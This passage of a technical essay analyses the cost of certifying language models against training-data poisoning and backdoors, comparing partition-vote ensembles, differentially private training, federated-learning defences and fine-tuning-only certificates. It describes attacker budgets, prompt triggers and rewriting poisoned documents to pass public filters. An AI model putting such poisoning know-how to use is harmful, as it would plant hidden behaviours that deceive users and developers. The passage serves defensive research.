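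The poisoned percentage of the training data matters more for damage to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power law with the poisoned fraction. A fraction as small as 0.00016% should have almost no visible effect.

### Why 250 documents take 501 models

To withstand 250 added documents, a partition vote needs a lead of 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them gives each model 0.52 billion, which is enough for 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

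Training all 501 models in such an ensemble takes about 1/500 of the computation needed to train one 13-billion-parameter model, because training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Running the ensemble takes about as much computation as running the large model, because the small models have 13 billion parameters in total. The drawback is lower quality, since each vote comes from a model 500 times smaller than the large one.

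If each model had its own 260 billion training tokens, it could have 13 billion parameters, but this would take 501 full training runs and 130 trillion tokens. That many tokens is ten times the 13 trillion in the pretraining data for Google's Gemma 2 27B (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

| Corpus, in tokens | Added documents to withstand | Models needed if all agree | Tokens per model | Parameters per model |
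|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 250 | 501 | 0.52 billion | 26 million |
| 260 billion | 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.13 billion | 6.5 million |
| 13 trillion | 250 | 501 | 26 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 13 trillion | 1,000 | 2,001 | 6.5 billion | 325 million |
| 13 trillion | 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.65 billion | 32 million |

With 13 trillion tokens, the developer could train 501 models of 1.3 billion parameters each. These could write fluent text, but generating each token would take 501 model calls.

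The table also assumes a level of agreement that models rarely reach on free text, as Ghitu and Wicker's 20-model ensembles showed. If the leading token is ahead by 70% of the votes, the developer needs 716 models to withstand 250 added documents. Since an altered document counts as two changes, withstanding 250 altered documents would take 1,001 models even with a unanimous vote.

A partition vote also does not cover the trigger in the prompt. To cover it as PECAN does, each of the 501 models would need a test-time certificate. With random deletion at 5,000 calls per certificate, generating each token would take about 2.5 million calls.

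### How much text a task needs

A better voting rule may not solve this problem. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* conjectures that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. The intuition is that if one example in every n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain one poisoned example on average.

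Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this for several simplified tasks, including one of pure memorization, where knowing the answer for one input reveals nothing about the others. Language models face a similar task when they learn an isolated fact, such as the birthplace of a little-known poet. If one document in a million mentions the birthplace, a corpus of 260 million documents contains about 260 mentions, and an attacker who adds 260 documents naming another town removes any statistical basis for preferring the true answer. Basic grammar appears in nearly every document, so a model can learn it from a small part of the corpus, and a vote could tolerate far more poisoned documents.

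The conjecture applies to each prediction separately, so a language model has no single limit. But suppose that some of a 13-billion-parameter model's abilities require 260 billion tokens of training text. N/n is then 1 for a corpus of that size and 50 for a corpus of 13 trillion tokens. The conjecture leaves a constant factor open, so these limits are only rough, but they suggest that protecting such abilities against 250 documents would take a corpus of at least tens of trillions of tokens, whatever the defence.

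Wang, Levine and Feizi also tested how much a vote improves when its models can learn from less data. They changed how they made altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, models then needed about half as much data for similar accuracy, and the partition vote tolerated about twice as many poisoned images. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, models needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many poisoned images. A comparable gain in data efficiency during pretraining would allow a vote among 501 larger models, or among more models of the same quality.

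### Privacy-based training

Differentially private training lets one model use the whole corpus. Sinha and colleagues used one such method, DP-SGD, to pretrain VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with privacy settings of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With these settings, changing one unit of training data can raise the probability of any result to at most e² (about 7.4) times its original value, plus δ.

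If the attacker poisons one unit, in the worst case the leading answer becomes 7.4 times less likely and its closest rival 7.4 times more likely. The leading answer is safe if it starts out about 55 times as likely as the rival. With two poisoned units, it has to start out about 3,000 times as likely. With 250, the required ratio is e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits.

If the leading answer has a large enough share of the total probability, it can be certified as safe without comparing it with each rival. One poisoned unit can make all the rivals together at most 7.4 times as likely, so their combined probability stays below one half if the leading answer starts with at least 93.3% of the total.

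A probability of 93.3% here means that if the developer retrained the model many times with fresh randomness, 93.3% of the resulting models would give that answer. This share cannot be determined from a single trained model. The last column of the table shows how many of these models would have to give the same answer to establish the required share with 95% confidence.

| Poisoned units | Required ratio to the closest rival | Share that is always enough | Unanimous training runs needed |
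|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 93.3% | 43 |
| 2 | 2,981 | 99.1% | 326 |
| 3 | 162,755 | 99.88% | 2,416 |

Sinha and colleagues used 2,048 chips for a single training run. Training even 43 models at that scale to certify answers against one poisoned unit would be extremely expensive, and all 43 would then have to answer every prompt.

The unit that VaultGemma's guarantee covers is also smaller than a typical poisoned document. It is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, cut from documents that the developer has joined together. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length spans at least two sequences. Repeated copies of a sequence count separately, and some documents appear in the training data up to seven times.

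Joining documents before cutting the text into sequences creates another problem: a document added by an attacker may shift the text after it, changing many later sequences. A certificate that counts documents would need the data to be prepared so that adding one document leaves the other sequences unchanged.

The ratios above are pessimistic because they use only one pair of values for ε and δ. A privacy profile, the approach taken in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, can give a better bound. A standard approximation puts the effect of one sequence, in standard deviations, at

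q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) - 1)),

where q is the chance that a sequence enters a given training step, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise level. For VaultGemma, T is 100,000 and σ is 0.614. If the corpus contains 13 trillion tokens, q is about 0.00004, which makes the effect about 0.047 standard deviations.

By this estimate, a leading answer with a 90% share could withstand about 27 poisoned sequences, and 29 unanimous runs would be enough to establish that share. But 250 documents of 1,680 tokens, placed at random, would appear in about 660 sequences. Their combined effect would be about 31 standard deviations, far more than any measurable vote share could withstand.

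Private training also lowered the model's quality. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the scores were 11.2% and 39.8%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. More noise would strengthen the certificate but probably reduce quality further.

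Private training may still protect a model in practice even when the proof gives no useful bound. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*) fine-tuned four models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, some repeated 50 times. With private training at ε = 5, their attacks recovered none of these, although the simple bound for 50 copies allows a factor of e²⁵⁰. The experiment measured leaks of private data, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

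### Poison sent by participants

In federated training, which Omar's survey singled out, participants train on their own texts and send only the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious participant does not need poisoned texts, because it can send the server any weight changes it chooses.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a certificate against backdoors in federated learning. In each training round, the server limits the size of the averaged model's weights and adds Gaussian noise to them. After training, many noisy copies of the final model vote on each input. The certificate depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the size of the trigger. The experiments used logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model.

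Adding noise to every weight becomes harder as models grow. Suppose each weight of a 13-billion-parameter model receives noise with standard deviation σ. The noise across all the weights then has a total length of about 114,000σ, but a typical vote can certify against an attack of length only about σ. The noise is therefore about 100,000 times as large as the attack it can certify against.

A partition vote avoids this by dividing the participants into groups and training one model per group. It needs at least 2k + 1 groups to withstand k malicious participants, however many texts each one corrupts. For example, if ten of 1,000 organisations are malicious, the server needs at least 21 groups of about 48 organisations. This could suit hospitals that know one another, but it suits a public app less well because one attacker can register thousands of accounts and join every group.

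### Certifying only the fine-tuning

A developer who trusts the pretrained model can certify only the data used after pretraining, as Ghitu and Wicker did with their 500 tool-calling models. Fine-tuning the copies takes little compute, and most of the compute goes to running all of them for every answer.

Storing the copies is more manageable. Five hundred and one complete copies of a 13-billion-parameter model would contain 6.5 trillion weights. But if fine-tuning changes only small add-on matrices, with 1% as many weights as the model, the developer can store one shared model and 501 sets of these matrices, which together take about six times the memory of a single model.

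The number of examples per copy could be a tighter limit. In *Homeopathic Learning*, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough to plant a behaviour. Withstanding 500 added examples takes 1,001 copies, each fine-tuned on about 100 examples. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling models learned from that many, but 100 examples may be too few to teach a model to hold an open-ended conversation.

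A certificate can be useful even when it covers only part of an answer. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker imagine an AI assistant that prepares a bank transfer for an employee and marks which tokens have a certificate. If the amount has no certificate, the employee knows to check it before sending the money.

Private training also becomes more practical at this stage, because a developer can repeat a short fine-tuning run hundreds of times. Establishing a 99% share with 95% confidence takes 299 unanimous runs. To withstand 250 poisoned examples with that share, the simple bound requires an ε below 0.016 per example, compared with 2 per sequence for VaultGemma. A privacy profile would allow a larger ε, but the noise could still prevent the model from learning much from a small dataset.

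All these certificates take the pretrained weights as given, and testing cannot show in general that the weights are clean, because some backdoors are undetectable. To establish that they are clean, the developer would need proof of which documents, code and random numbers went into pretraining, and good reason to believe that the documents were clean.

Filtering provides some evidence of that but no guarantee. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the filter removes 97.5% of them, 250 remain. Measuring the filter's error rate on known attacks does not help much either, since an attacker can rewrite documents until they pass a publicly available filter.

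A developer could also train on the trusted part of the corpus first and certify the rest. Suppose 100 billion of the 260 billion tokens come from sources the developer trusts. The developer pretrains one model on those tokens, makes 501 copies and continues training each copy on a separate share of the remaining 160 billion, or about 0.32 billion tokens per copy. In total, this takes about as much computation as training one model on the whole corpus, and a unanimous vote withstands 250 documents added to the untrusted part.

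Each answer would still require running 501 full-sized copies of the model. The copies might also agree mainly on what they had learned from the trusted text, because a fact that appears on only 100 untrusted web pages would reach at most 100 copies, too few for a majority.
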